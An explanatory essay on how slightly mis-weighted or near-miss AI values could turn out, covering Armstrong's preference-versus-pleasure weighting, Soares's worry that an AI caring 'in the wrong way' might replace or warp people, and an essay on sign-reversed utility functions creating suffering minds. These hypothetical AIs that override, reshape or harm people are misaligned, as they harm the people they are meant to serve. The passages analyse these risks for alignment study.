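Armstrong is more optimistic about agents that weigh our values differently from us. He imagines an AI that maximises q × P + (1 − q) × H, where P measures how well it satisfies people's preferences and H measures their pleasure. At q = 5%, people are generally happy, and the AI follows their preferences if doing so doesn't make them unhappy. At q = 95%, people can achieve almost anything they want that doesn't cause great misery. These futures could be extremely different, but Armstrong considers all of them acceptable. He thinks few people would risk the survival of the universe to move q within that range. The danger lies near q = 0% and q = 100%, where one of the two values might count for nothing.

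A commenter asked why 5% wasn't already too close to the end, since if the AI's choice halved P, and P turned out to be what mattered, the loss would be as bad as a 50% chance of extinction. Armstrong answered that human preferences are too loosely defined for any exact value of q to be correct. He added that people care much more about losing something they value than about getting extra of it, so he wants each preference to have some real influence on the future. He admitted the argument was still rather loose.

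How much of P a 5% weight preserves depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose P and H compete for one budget. If the value of each is the square root of its share of the budget, a 5% weight on P leaves it at 5% of its maximum. If the value of each is instead s/(s + 0.01), where s is its share, the same weight leaves P at 96%. Armstrong's conclusion is plausible in the second case, but in the first P loses far more than the half that the commenter feared. Armstrong's example also includes only human values, and its smallest weight is 5%, which is 50,000 times a millionth, so it offers little reassurance about an agent whose values are mostly alien.

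### Caring in the wrong way

An AI might also care about something similar to human welfare but not identical to it. Soares compares this with people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. An AI that liked humanity might similarly replace us with an improved copy. Or it might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. Christiano replied that anyone who really wanted to help would notice that people hated the result and try something else. Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive but warp them.

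Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* on their book's website, that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because there are many reasons to act nicely and most don't lead to a good future for people. This is more worrying because sparing people would take so few resources. If an AI will use a billionth of its resources to satisfy a slight wish to keep people alive, it may just as readily use them to satisfy a slight wish to make people law-abiding or endlessly grateful.

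The website Reducing Suffering has an essay on near misses, in which designers get an AI's values almost right and the result is worse than if they hadn't tried. The simplest case is an AI with the human utility function but its sign reversed. In a less contrived case, an AI tries to fill the universe with happy minds but slightly misunderstands happiness, and the minds it creates suffer from severe depression or anxiety. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to create such minds for their own sake.

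The risk depends partly on what the designers want. Reversing a desire for more paperclips does little harm, because the universe would have contained very few anyway. A reversed desire to prevent suffering could do much more, since the universe could contain far more suffering than it otherwise would. If we expect a millionth of the possible suffering by default, giving an AI this desire could at best prevent that millionth, so a chance of more than one in a million that the sign gets reversed would make the attempt harmful on average.

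The essay's author expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as people put more work into alignment, because an AI's goals would be nowhere near ours with no alignment work and would match ours if the work were perfect. The author isn't sure that near misses cause more suffering overall than AIs with completely different goals. An AI that slightly misunderstood happiness might still know enough to avoid the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser might simulate minds in agony if that helped it make paperclips.
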